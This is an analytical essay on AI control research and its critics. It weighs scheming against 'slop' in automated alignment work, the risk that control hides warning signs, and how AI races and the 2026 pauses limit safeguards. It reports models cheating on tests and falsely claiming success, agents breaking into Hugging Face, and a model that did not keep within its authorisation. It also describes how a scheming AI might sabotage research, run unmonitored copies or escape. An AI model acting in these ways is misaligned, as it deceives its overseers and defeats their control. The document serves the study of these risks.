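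There are also good reasons to doubt that Anthropic has permanently doubled its pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. Before METR added the newest unreleased models, the estimate in Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 was 1.7. Zvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single jump at Mythos and no other change in pace. Infobae notes that METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. One year of data is also not enough to show that the faster pace will last.

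Outsiders cannot easily check any of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that explaining what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster too. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

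Anthropic sets its warning threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at about twice the normal pace of progress. In August it published a report that put the speed-up from AI below that level. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed less certainty in a private version, where its central estimate was just under two and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

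In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusions about the risks of automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the November assessment shows that Anthropic has now crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On METR's central figures, AI accounts for a speed-up of about 1.8 times, so whether Anthropic has crossed that threshold may depend on whether one counts all of the acceleration or only AI's share.

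Anthropic's position has moved closer to Cotra's. Zvi reports that the company amended its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, to warn that it "may imminently meet" its definition of AI self-improvement. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic had not found that any current model met the definition, but was still evaluating the data. The company also warned that its models might improve faster than it could develop and test safeguards, and admitted that it had not always noticed past accelerations immediately and might miss future ones. A company in that position could pass the control ceiling before noticing.

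None of this means today's AIs are at Min-H. Anthropic's researchers still use them mostly as assistants, and according to McCandlish's summary, METR thinks AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but it had no confidence in that conclusion.

It is harder to say how close today's AIs are to Max-C, because a high score on general tasks does not show how well an AI could evade safeguards. The skills that threaten control have advanced at different rates. Zvi describes how GLM 5.3, which is weaker than the leading models, broke into the Firefox browser on its own for about $1,000, although it failed against Chrome in similar situations. Human experts can do this too, so it falls short of the wildly superhuman hacking that Redwood fears. To Zvi, by contrast, persuasion seems to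 have improved little in 2026. OpenAI has also reported that its model's reasoning has become harder to monitor, which would make control more difficult even if other abilities stayed the same. An AI needs a large enough advantage in only one of these areas to defeat the safeguards that depend on that area, so control could reach its ceiling while the AI is still unremarkable in the others.

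## Does control address the main danger or only a small part of it?

Even if control works at every capability level it is meant for, it might leave most of the danger unaddressed. John Wentworth argued this in January 2025 in *The Case Against AI Control Research*. He thinks the AIs Redwood wants to control are unlikely to cause the catastrophe themselves. In his view, they are more likely to do safety research that is wrong without any intent to deceive, and people will then rely on it to build a superintelligence.

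### Disaster without scheming

In Wentworth's deliberately simplified picture, companies first build transformatively useful AI of roughly human ability, and later build superintelligence. The superintelligence will probably kill or permanently disempower everyone unless somebody has already solved some hard technical problems that nobody yet knows how to solve. People who favour control hope that the early AI will solve them. Wentworth accepts that an early AI might scheme successfully, and he thinks the 2 to 20 per cent chance many researchers give this is sensible, but he thinks most of the danger comes later.

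He extrapolates his typical path to disaster from how AI companies behave today. A company builds an AI that greatly speeds up research, and its alignment team asks the AI how to align a superintelligence. The AI produces "slop", meaning work that looks fine but isn't. The team can't test the proposal on a real superintelligence without risking everyone's lives, and having worked only on weaker systems, they don't understand the problem well enough to spot the flaw by thinking about it. They conclude that they have succeeded. The company applies the supposed solution, lets its AI improve itself, and discovers the mistake too late, if at all. All of this could happen even if the company's safeguards against scheming worked perfectly.

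Wentworth adds several variants. The AI might flatter the researchers by finding clever arguments for ideas they already like. If they ask it to attack its own proposal, it might give them reassuring arguments with fatal gaps, because convincing a few particular people is easier than solving the problem. Somebody might correctly conclude that the AI isn't scheming, but its research could still be wrong. In other variants the company never asks for the research, wants it only for show, or implements a simplified version that doesn't work.

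One reader asked whether an AI that had solved famous problems in physics or biology would already have proved that it could do better than slop. Wentworth expects the same AIs to produce real breakthroughs in those fields but slop in alignment. Training rewards an AI for work that its evaluators approve of. Evaluators mostly approve of correct answers when they can check the work, but when they can't, they have predictable biases, and work that plays to those biases may score higher than good work.

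Another reader thought that an AI as good as a human researcher would at least know when it was producing slop. Wentworth replied that a language model might write excellent research for one prompt and imitate a mediocre researcher for another, without considering what a better researcher would write. Even an AI that understood the danger would need a reason to avoid it, and ordinary training might not provide one.

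Adding generations of AI between the first useful one and superintelligence doesn't remove the problem. The last generation before superintelligence must solve the alignment of superintelligence. The generation before it must make that AI safe and get it to do the research properly, and so on back to the people who started the chain. If there are five such steps and each has a 90 per cent chance of going well, the whole chain has only a 59 per cent chance. Control helps with the early steps, but the later ones depend on research that people may be unable to judge.

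Wentworth also doubts that lessons from controlling early AI would survive even modest changes in how AI works, let alone carry over to superintelligence. He imagines an AI whose reasoning has grown from a readable train of thought into something like the records of a simulated society. Nobody could read more than a small fraction of these records. Someone in the society would probably be discussing deception even if the system as a whole was aligned. What its members wrote might also reveal little about what the system did, just as a charity can talk constantly about poverty without reducing it.

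### What Wentworth and Shlegeris disagree about

Shlegeris called this a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but replied that stopping early AIs from escaping or massively sabotaging research still seemed "quite robustly good". An escaped AI could also make the later danger worse, for instance by pushing developers to build an uncontrollable superintelligence they would otherwise have put off.

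Shlegeris also counts getting useful research out of scheming AIs as part of control, and Redwood hoped to work on it more. He wants people to study how to get useful research out of AIs that aren't scheming, too, but regards this as a separate problem that needs somewhat different techniques. Wentworth's case centres on slop from AIs that aren't scheming, which mostly falls outside control as Shlegeris defines it.

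About eight months later, Wentworth commented that neither he nor Shlegeris had really answered the other. Wentworth expects scheming in early AIs to be unlikely, or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. They had identified this disagreement but, Wentworth said, "we haven't had that debate".

Shlegeris said Wentworth's position seemed to require that it would not matter if huge numbers of AIs as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann were scheming against people, which he found crazy. Wentworth answered that he was adding up several ways this situation might never arise. The decisive AIs might come before there are huge numbers of such systems. Reading an AI's reasoning might remain a good enough way to catch scheming. The AIs might not scheme by default, or might fail to cooperate with one another. The future might also be so strange that the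 whole picture is wrong.

Wentworth added that if slop and scheming both stayed near their current levels, slop would be by far the bigger obstacle to using AI for alignment. Shlegeris thinks slop would be much harder to deal with if the AIs were also scheming. He suggested that simple consistency checks would make it hard for an AI to lie about a research question. Wentworth replied that a bad answer would more likely contain a natural mistake, perhaps one that most human experts also make, and that an AI could repeat such a mistake quite consistently.

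Wentworth's reasons make it plausible that scheming is not the largest problem. They are much weaker grounds for not guarding against it, because he has no measurements showing that any of the ways he suggests of avoiding it will be available. As one reader pointed out, control could matter five or ten times less than dealing with slop and still be necessary, because a plan that relies on AI research fails if either scheming or slop goes unnoticed.

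Another reader argued that several of Wentworth's variants are failures of leadership, which no kind of technical research would prevent. Wentworth disagreed, saying that in a well-understood field such as electrical engineering, managers can apply the knowledge more easily, regulators can write rules based on it, and average researchers are less likely to fool themselves. That is a good argument for deeper understanding, but such understanding would not help if a company never consults its alignment team.

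Redwood also has a more modest goal than the one Wentworth describes. A handoff would leave the problem of superintelligence to the AIs that take over the work, so the early research would have less to solve. However, people would still have to judge whether those AIs were trustworthy, and slop could mislead them about that too.

### Whether people can check the research

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute have since developed this worry in more detail. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next is not scheming, and worry that it could produce a convincing safety assessment containing errors nobody has noticed. They assume that the first generation is honest and set sabotage aside. They also set aside the case in which nobody finds a way to align the next AI, because people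 would then at least know that they had failed.

Much alignment work requires judgements that have no clear test and that people tend to get wrong. Researchers can't put a powerful AI where it could do serious harm to see what it does. They rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and must then judge how well the results predict what a powerful AI would do in that situation. Scientists often correct bad judgements through repeated experiments, as physicists did when they gave up the aether, the medium thought to carry light. In alignment, researchers may discover their error only when a misaligned AI is released.

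Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why reviewers may miss more errors in research done by AIs than in research done by people. Training an AI on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AIs may make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a file a name from which a model can tell that it is being tested. They may also produce more work than people have time to check, or use arguments that nobody can follow.

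Even correct papers can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose that a company starts with a 30 per cent chance that its next AI is scheming, and that each of ten papers provides evidence that halves the odds. If $k$ is the number of papers that count as independent evidence, the remaining chance $p$ is given by

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{0.3}{0.7}\times\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{k}$$

If all ten papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.04 per cent. If they all rest on one shared assumption, and so count as a single paper, the chance is still about 18 per cent. AIs with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions.

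Milder versions of the problem already exist. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Greenblatt reports that AIs often oversell their work, fail to mention problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on larger or harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests with impossible or unfinished tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of samples. People can still catch many of these errors fairly easily, but they would be harder to catch in a long argument about whether a new AI is safe.

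The best evidence on the other side comes from experiments in which AIs did useful alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked teams of AI researchers built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, in small models. The AI researchers proposed training methods, tried them and built on what worked. Their best methods reduced all ten behaviours, and the trained models did better than the untrained ones on tests that the AI researchers had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

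The AIs also beat proposals from 28 experienced human researchers on all seven behaviours for which people had submitted ideas. The conditions favoured the AIs, because each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after a trial, while an AI team's score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the AIs cost about $4 an hour in computing, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

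In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning an early version of the somewhat more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. Wentworth's chain depends on a similar step, in which one AI helps align a stronger one. But the capability gap was small, the early version had already had some alignment-related training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the audit that produced the score. The experiment also didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

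These results count against any claim that alignment research done by AIs will be nothing but slop. They are weaker evidence about the research Wentworth has in mind, because Chen and colleagues chose problems that people already knew how to measure. When the AIs optimised for only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others. The researchers could see this because they had other tests, but such tests may not exist for a superintelligence.

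The experiment also suggests that control can help with some slop. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts and excluded all 39. In most of these, the AI re-ran an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Monitoring can catch an AI that cheats for a better score as well as one that schemes for power. However, Chen and colleagues note that their AIs were not trying hard to avoid detection, and they recommend better control measures for AIs that might.

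Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, suggests in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that people could use the research they can test to get better at judging the research they can't. For example, AIs could run many experiments on how to detect scheming, or on how people can supervise work they don't fully understand. He still expects research that people can check only by thinking about it to be harder to automate. His proposal would narrow the gap that worries Wentworth, but somebody would still have to decide when the improved methods were good enough to trust.

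### A worked example with two phases

One reader of Wentworth's essay put numbers on the disagreement. Humanity first has to survive the early AIs (phase one) and then superintelligence (phase two). If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the risks in the two phases, the chance of surviving both is

$$S = (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

The reader set phase-one risk at 10 per cent and phase-two risk at 99 per cent, which gives a 0.9 per cent chance of survival. In this example, spending an extra billion dollars on control would halve phase-one risk to 5 per cent and raise the chance of survival to 0.95 per cent. Spending it on alignment would cut phase-two risk to 98 per cent and raise the chance of survival to 1.8 per cent, a gain 18 times as large. Even if control removed all phase-one risk, the chance of survival would rise only to 1 per cent.

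The reader nevertheless took this as an argument for funding both, since a small increase in humanity's chance of survival is worth far more than a billion dollars. That is right, but it doesn't show how to divide a limited number of researchers between the two.

With a phase-two risk of 30 per cent, survival starts at 63 per cent. Halving phase-one risk through control raises it to 66.5 per cent. If spending the billion dollars on alignment again cuts phase-two risk by one percentage point, survival rises only to 63.9 per cent, and control is the better investment. But the reader had chosen the original figures on the assumption that the money roughly doubles the odds of surviving whichever phase it is spent on. Doubling the odds here cuts phase-two risk from 30 to 17.6 per cent, making alignment the better investment again.

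| Phase-two risk at the start | After spending on alignment | Survival with no extra spending | Survival with more control | Survival with more alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 0.9% | 0.95% | 1.8% |
| 30% | 29% | 63% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| 30% | 17.6% | 63% | 66.5% | 74.1% |

So the result depends on how much progress on aligning superintelligence the money can buy, as well as on how dangerous superintelligence is. Halving phase-one risk improves the chance of survival by about an eighteenth, whatever the phase-two risk. To match that, alignment spending has to cut phase-two risk by just 0.06 percentage points if it starts at 99 per cent, but by 3.9 points if it starts at 30 per cent. Someone who thinks superintelligence is very dangerous might still prefer control if they believed nobody knew how to make progress on aligning it.

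The example also treats the phases as separate, which Shlegeris would dispute. If control prevented AIs from sabotaging safety research, it would lower phase-two risk too. With the original figures, control would match alignment if it brought phase-two risk down from 99 to about 98.1 per cent. But if control raised phase-two risk to just over 99.05 per cent, its whole benefit would disappear.

### Whether control hides the warning signs

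Alignment researcher Jan Kulveit argues in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (March 2025) that control could raise the later risk. He thinks control makes little difference if alignment is going well. If alignment is failing, he argues, control may prevent moderately large accidents that would have warned people of the danger, and leave the world facing a full takeover later.

Kulveit bases his argument on the idea that society already resists takeover by any single agent. Overthrowing the Chinese government, for example, is not easy. He expects that in most cases where control would stop a misaligned AI, the rest of the world would have stopped it anyway, after some visible damage. People might then demand serious action. If the company's own safeguards stopped the AI, he expects the company would say vaguely that they had worked as designed, because a full account could threaten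 its survival.

Kulveit compares control to a dam that holds back the floods that come every one, five or ten years but not the fifty-year flood. People feel safe and build houses near the river, so the big flood does more damage than it would have without the dam. He also points to aviation, where regulators often acted on known problems only after people had died.

In reply, Greenblatt said it would be surprising if the best way to get evidence of danger was to avoid looking for it. He asked Kulveit for examples of accidents that control would prevent, but that would provoke a strong response and be low-risk enough to be worth having. The clearest case he could think of was a weak AI that escapes with less than a 1 per cent chance of taking over but does enough obvious damage to frighten people. He considers this unlikely because he doesn't expect AIs to cause that much open harm until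 they have a plausible chance of taking over.

Greenblatt also thinks that most of an AI's best strategies would never produce a public accident. The AI might secretly run unmonitored copies of itself inside the company, or sabotage research and the training of later models. If the company didn't catch this, nobody would, so less control would mean less evidence. He sees escape as the main exception, though even an escaped AI might go unnoticed.

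Kulveit replied that it matters who gets the evidence. A safety team may learn that its model tried to sabotage something while the public learns nothing, and he doesn't expect the company to shut down because of what the team found. He also thinks that seeking power invisibly is much harder than seeking it openly, so even quite clever AIs would make mistakes that others could see. With control in place, the AIs that got through would be more capable and better at hiding, so he would rather problems became public while the AIs are weaker.

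His example was Sydney, the persona of an early Microsoft chatbot that alarmed users with its behaviour in 2023. He guessed that good control would have prevented the episode and the public attention it brought. Greenblatt doubted that Sydney had done much to motivate society to respond, and he didn't expect many similar incidents in future.

Others objected on different grounds. One commenter thought it wrong to allow a medium-sized catastrophe because of a guess about how people would react. Kulveit answered that he was not suggesting that anyone cause accidents on purpose. Another commenter asked whether Kulveit's argument would also support publishing the weights of very capable AIs, since that would produce plenty of visible harm. This commenter expected such a policy to kill many people and make it much harder to slow AI development.

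Greenblatt's argument is stronger for sabotage inside a company, where outsiders would see nothing without monitoring. Kulveit's is stronger for weak AIs that behave strangely in public, and for companies that don't disclose what their safeguards catch. His objection would be much weaker if companies had to publish detailed reports of serious incidents, though a foiled attempt might still frighten people less than real damage. Such evidence also might not change what companies do.

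### Faster research on stronger AI

Control could also raise the later risk by making AI more useful. One of Wentworth's readers asked why methods for getting research out of AIs would help alignment more than the race to superintelligence. The reader argued that alignment would not catch up if these methods sped up both equally.

Suppose that, without AI's help, solving alignment would take 30 years of research and building an uncontrollable AI would take 10. If AI speeds up both tenfold, alignment takes three years and the uncontrollable AI takes one. The gap shrinks from 20 years to two, but the uncontrollable AI still comes first. For alignment to finish first, its research would have to speed up more than three times as much as capability research.

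More likely, safety research will speed up less than capability research. On the roadmap's rough rule, a tenfold speed-up in AI research makes safety research only about four times as fast, so alignment would take seven and a half years in this example. One reason to expect this gap, given by Bowkis and colleagues, is that capability researchers can usually measure whether a change has worked and try again. Chen and colleagues also warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability once the failures that matter appear only over days of work.

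Shlegeris replied that this objection applies to almost any method that gives AI developers more options. He didn't claim that this made the objection wrong, but he still thought it was a good bet to develop methods that let companies use AI with less loss of safety.

The objection is weaker for control than for work that makes AI better at research. If an AI is honest, safeguards against scheming do little to improve its work and may slow it down. If it is scheming, control speeds up capability research only to the extent that it prevents sabotage of that research. For example, if sabotage would destroy 80 per cent of the value of an AI's safety research but only 20 per cent of the value of its capability research, preventing all of it would make the safety research five times as valuable and the capability research only 1.25 times as valuable.

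Nobody knows whether a scheming AI would divide its sabotage like that. It might prefer to sabotage safety research, because bad work is harder to detect there and because it might want capability to get ahead of safety. But a new superintelligence could threaten earlier AIs as well as people, so an AI that couldn't align its successor might have reason to hold back capability research too. Readers who discussed this suggested motives for both but gave no evidence about which was more likely.

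This calculation also leaves out control's indirect effect on companies' incentives. If scheming or obvious misbehaviour made AIs too unreliable to use, solving that problem would give companies a stronger incentive to build smarter AIs. Control might then speed up development even if it favoured safety research within each company.

The reader who raised the objection said a control plan should include a way to get a pause. Redwood's plan already asks companies to delay superintelligence while weaker AI does the critical work. In the earlier example, a company that followed this advice could give the alignment research its three years, or even its seven and a half, provided its rivals also waited.

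## Can control work if developers are racing?

A company that keeps its AIs under control and puts off building stronger ones depends on its rivals to wait too, and in a race they may not. Racing weakens control by shortening a developer's lead time, which is how long the developer can slow down before a less careful rival reaches the same capability. Racing also makes the developer less willing to accept the expense, delay and inconvenience of safeguards.

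These problems can occur separately. A company might refuse to pay for safeguards even with a two-year lead, or it might be willing to pay almost anything for them but lead by only a few weeks.

### What a company will pay for safeguards

Safeguards that slow a developer down use up its lead. Suppose a rival is $L$ months behind and works at the pace the developer would keep without safeguards. If the safeguards cut the developer's pace by a fraction $c$, the rival catches up after $t$ months, where

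$$t = \frac{L}{c}$$

If a company has a three-month lead, safeguards that slow it by 10 per cent let its rival catch up after 30 months. Safeguards that halve its pace let the rival catch up after six months, and stopping altogether uses up the lead in three. A company can therefore use safeguards that slow it only slightly, even in a fairly close race, without quickly losing its lead. But the formula applies only if both companies advance steadily. If better AI makes development faster, falling slightly behind early could leave a company much further behind later. A company that is level with its rival would fall behind as soon as safeguards slowed it.

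Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, describes four regimes that differ in how much a developer will do to prevent disaster from misaligned AI:

- *Safety case*: the developer wants a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its AIs are safe enough to use. Shlegeris usually takes this to mean a chance of less than 1 per cent that they escape in the first year of deployment, and less than 5 per cent if they try hard to defeat the safeguards.
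- *Rushed reasonable developer*: the developer takes the danger seriously but is in too much of a hurry to implement safeguards carefully or err on the side of caution.
- *Rushed unreasonable developer*: the developer is bad at implementing safeguards and unwilling to put much effort into them.
- *Existential war*: the developer is fighting an enemy, perhaps a hostile country or other AIs, and considers defeat as bad as an AI takeover. It therefore accepts much larger risks.

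Shlegeris's two figures for a safety case are a 5 per cent chance that the AIs escape if they try hard to, and a 1 per cent overall risk of escape. These are consistent if there is a 20 per cent chance that the AIs try hard, and they never escape otherwise. If the chance that they try hard is 30 per cent, the overall risk rises to 1.5 per cent, which is too high. To bring it back to 1 per cent, the developer would have to cut the success rate to about 3.3 per cent.

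It would also be hard to show that a model met the standard. Control evaluations have a wide margin of error, so one good result would not be enough. Shlegeris thinks developers probably won't hold themselves to this standard anyway, because competition is too strong.

He therefore wants research on safeguards that need little computing power and don't complicate other people's work, since even a small safety team inside a careless company might get those adopted. One reader who had worked at Google replied that almost no useful measures leave everyone else's work unchanged, though he thought reviewing records of internal AI use after the fact might come close.

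The control ceiling depends partly on how much a company will sacrifice for safeguards, so a company willing to sacrifice less has a lower ceiling. For example, a company that would accept a 30 per cent slowdown might safely run an AI that a company willing to accept only 3 per cent could not. In a race, the ceiling could drop below the capability needed for a handoff even if adequate safeguards were available.

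### How much research fits into the lead

In October 2025, Greenblatt outlined plans for different levels of political will to reduce the risk. Plan A needs strong international cooperation and gives people about ten years for safety work. Under Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. Plan C relies on the leading AI company to use its own lead of two to nine months for safety work. Under Plan D, a small team inside a company works with limited computing power and almost no lead time. Plan E is for a world with almost no dedicated effort, where the priority is to increase political will.

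The lead times in the table are Greenblatt's. The other figures, which he did not calculate, come from putting his lead times into Redwood's formula, $T = s + W/a$, with Redwood's three months for setting up safeguards.

| Plan | Lead time | Research completed if AI makes it 30 times as fast | Speed-up needed to complete 30 years of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 years | about 290 years | 3 times |
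| B | 1 to 3 years | 22.5 to 82.5 years | 40 to 11 times |
| C | 2 to 9 months | none to 15 years | 60 times with a nine-month lead, impossible with two months |
| D | almost none | none | impossible |

A nine-month lead leaves six months after the set-up, enough for 15 of the 30 years of research. A company with a two-month lead would lose it before finishing the set-up. A company would also be wise to save some of its lead for after the handoff, because the AIs in charge would need time to make their successors safe. Saving one month would cut the 15 years of research to 12.5.

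Finishing the thirty years within nine months would take a 60-fold speed-up in safety research. By the roadmap's rough rule, AI research as a whole would then have to run about 920 times as fast. The top of Larsen's range for an AI just capable enough for a handoff is only 100 times. An AI far beyond that level might well be above the control ceiling, so a company that tried to make up for a short lead with a stronger AI could lose control of it.

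At the levels Larsen does consider likely, AI would speed up safety research by 2.6 to 16 times, so six months would produce the equivalent of 1.3 to 8 years of research. Plan C can therefore succeed only if a safe handoff needs much less than thirty years of research, or if people have done much of it beforehand.

A hurried company gains a lot from preparing early. If it finished its set-up before the useful AI arrived, a nine-month lead would give it 22.5 years of research at the thirtyfold rate, and a two-month lead would give it five years. If it still had three months of set-up left and only a two-month lead, making the AI twice as fast would not help.

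In the roadmap published with *AI 2040*, Greenblatt and Larsen assume that a company following Plan C has a lead of one to twelve months and is willing to slow down for several months. They still call a misaligned AI takeover arguably the most likely outcome, and they expect real companies to act less reasonably. Control may reduce the risk considerably under Plan C, but Greenblatt and Larsen, two of control's strongest supporters, don't expect it to make the plan safe.

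Real leads seem to be near the short end of these ranges. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. eWeek's *Anthropic CEO* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put Chinese companies about six months behind at the start of 2026. In a post on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, but that Chinese laboratories are not far behind in model intelligence.

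These estimates are a strong reason for American companies to cooperate. A company acting alone would have a few months at most, and set-up might take nearly all of that. If the companies all slowed down together, they could use their six-to-twelve-month lead over China. At the thirtyfold rate, the time left after set-up would be enough for 7.5 to 22.5 years of research, without any agreement with China. They would not gain this time if slower progress in the United States also meant tighter limits on what they could spend on safety, or if Chinese developers could copy or steal their work.

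### Whether a careful company should slow down alone

In June 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's internal research institute, wrote that an effective way to slow AI development would probably be good. Their main reservation, quoted in The Insider's *Компания Anthropic, создавшая Claude, призвала притормозить развитие ИИ*, is that slowing down could make everyone less safe if it only let the least careful developers catch up. They want the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing, along with a way to check that everyone complies, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns ‘self-improving AI’ could arrive sooner than expected*.

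Suppose that a careful company would have a 30 per cent chance of causing a takeover if it reached dangerous AI first, and a careless one a 60 per cent chance. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the careless company gets there first, the overall risk is

$$0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.36$$

Now the careful company slows down to improve its safeguards. This cuts its own risk to 20 per cent but doubles the chance that the careless company is first, to 40 per cent. The overall risk is still 36 per cent, so the better safeguards have not reduced it. If both companies slowed down by the same amount, the chance that the careless one is first would stay at 20 per cent and the overall risk would fall to 28 per cent.

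The argument is valid but easy to abuse. Every company can regard itself as the careful one, and none can measure the probabilities that would show whether slowing down unilaterally does more harm than good. A company that wanted to keep going for commercial reasons could make the same argument.

A reader of Shlegeris's essay found it very hard to imagine an AI company giving way even to a rival it considered responsible. Companies keep important advances secret, so it is hard for them to know when a rival is far ahead. The reader suggested finding ways for a company to prove its lead without revealing how it got there. Other companies could then make binding promises to give way to a rival that proved a large enough lead. That would end the race without a treaty, but only if the winner could be trusted to use its lead for safety.

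### How far companies slowed down in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages risk from its models, and dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If Amodei is right that US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, the company may seldom have such a lead.

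In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi reports that critic Nathan Calvin listed the change among decisions that made him question what kind of company Anthropic is. Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices the company had made, such as delaying its Mythos model. Zvi accepts that they were sacrifices, but notes that Anthropic had other strong reasons for several of them.

OpenAI slowed down after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. It paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, after further incidents, it announced a wider pause covering all other training of its most capable models, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026). It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably kept to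 what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

By early December, about ten weeks after that report, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi called the latest frontier model. The release doesn't show whether OpenAI had fixed the problems with GPT-6.1 or had become more willing to accept the risk. OpenAI was already measuring a stronger internal model.

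Anthropic slowed down even though no new incident forced it to. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety and security by then. It also paused the general release of new frontier models. The delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, who found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Control needs this kind of work because safeguards are of little use if an AI can break into the computers that run them.

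One reading of these events is that companies can slow down in the middle of a race. Two leading developers stopped commercially important work, one of them as a precaution. Anthropic had only just sold shares to the public, so it risked disappointing new investors. Its share price was up about 8 per cent on the morning Amodei announced the delay, though the rise may have had other causes, and the shares had recently fallen below their offer price.

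The other reading is that companies slow down only briefly. The pauses of known length lasted weeks, while Plan C requires a company to give up months. Anthropic's six-week pause would cover half of Redwood's three-month set-up. Even if the set-up were complete and AI made safety research thirty times as fast, six weeks would yield less than four years' worth of research. If AI only doubled the pace, which may be more realistic today, they would yield three months' worth. A company that delays the start of one model's training can also keep improving the models it already has.

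Not every rival waited, either. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei called Anthropic's delay "very substantial" for a race this close, which suggests that companies think they have little time to spare.

The 2026 pauses fit the second reading better. They show that a company can pause for several weeks to deal with a danger it recognises. No leading developer has yet given up most of its lead, but the advice for Plan C depends on a company doing that just when its AIs are becoming most useful.

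### Proposals to slow the whole industry

Amodei's proposals are meant to make longer delays possible. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group could take over the entire internet. His essay links to an open letter on pacing from employees of AI companies.

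In 2023, when people first called for a pause, Amodei thought it made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment. By the arithmetic for Plan B, one extra year at the thirtyfold rate would produce 22.5 years of research, and two would produce 52.5. A delay now would be worth much less, because AI still speeds up safety research only a little, but people could use it to finish the set-up before they need it.

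Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would first let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to employees', then democratic countries would coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and finally their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) compares the essay with the views of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had resigned over the danger, and finds that Amodei agreed with him about the problem but did not promise to slow down alone. American companies would need an exemption from antitrust law before they could discuss limits with one another.

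By the end of November, besides delaying its next model, Anthropic had introduced a 14-day wait before each new frontier model can help develop later ones. During those two weeks, the company's best AI can work on making future models safe but not on making them more capable, which is a small version of what Redwood recommends. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for legislation that includes such a wait and recommends making it 60 to 90 days.

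If a company produced a new frontier model every three months, a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by at most 15 per cent. A 60-day wait would lengthen it by up to two thirds, and a 90-day wait would nearly double it. The actual delays would be shorter, because older models could continue the research during the wait.

Amodei still considers it "infeasible and undesirable" to stop or pause AI development altogether. He wants democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states, expects great benefits from AI, and believes people can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi asks whether Amodei would want a pause if every relevant country joined, since fear of China could not then be the reason to refuse. Zvi also thinks America has a larger lead than Amodei believes, which would leave more room for caution.

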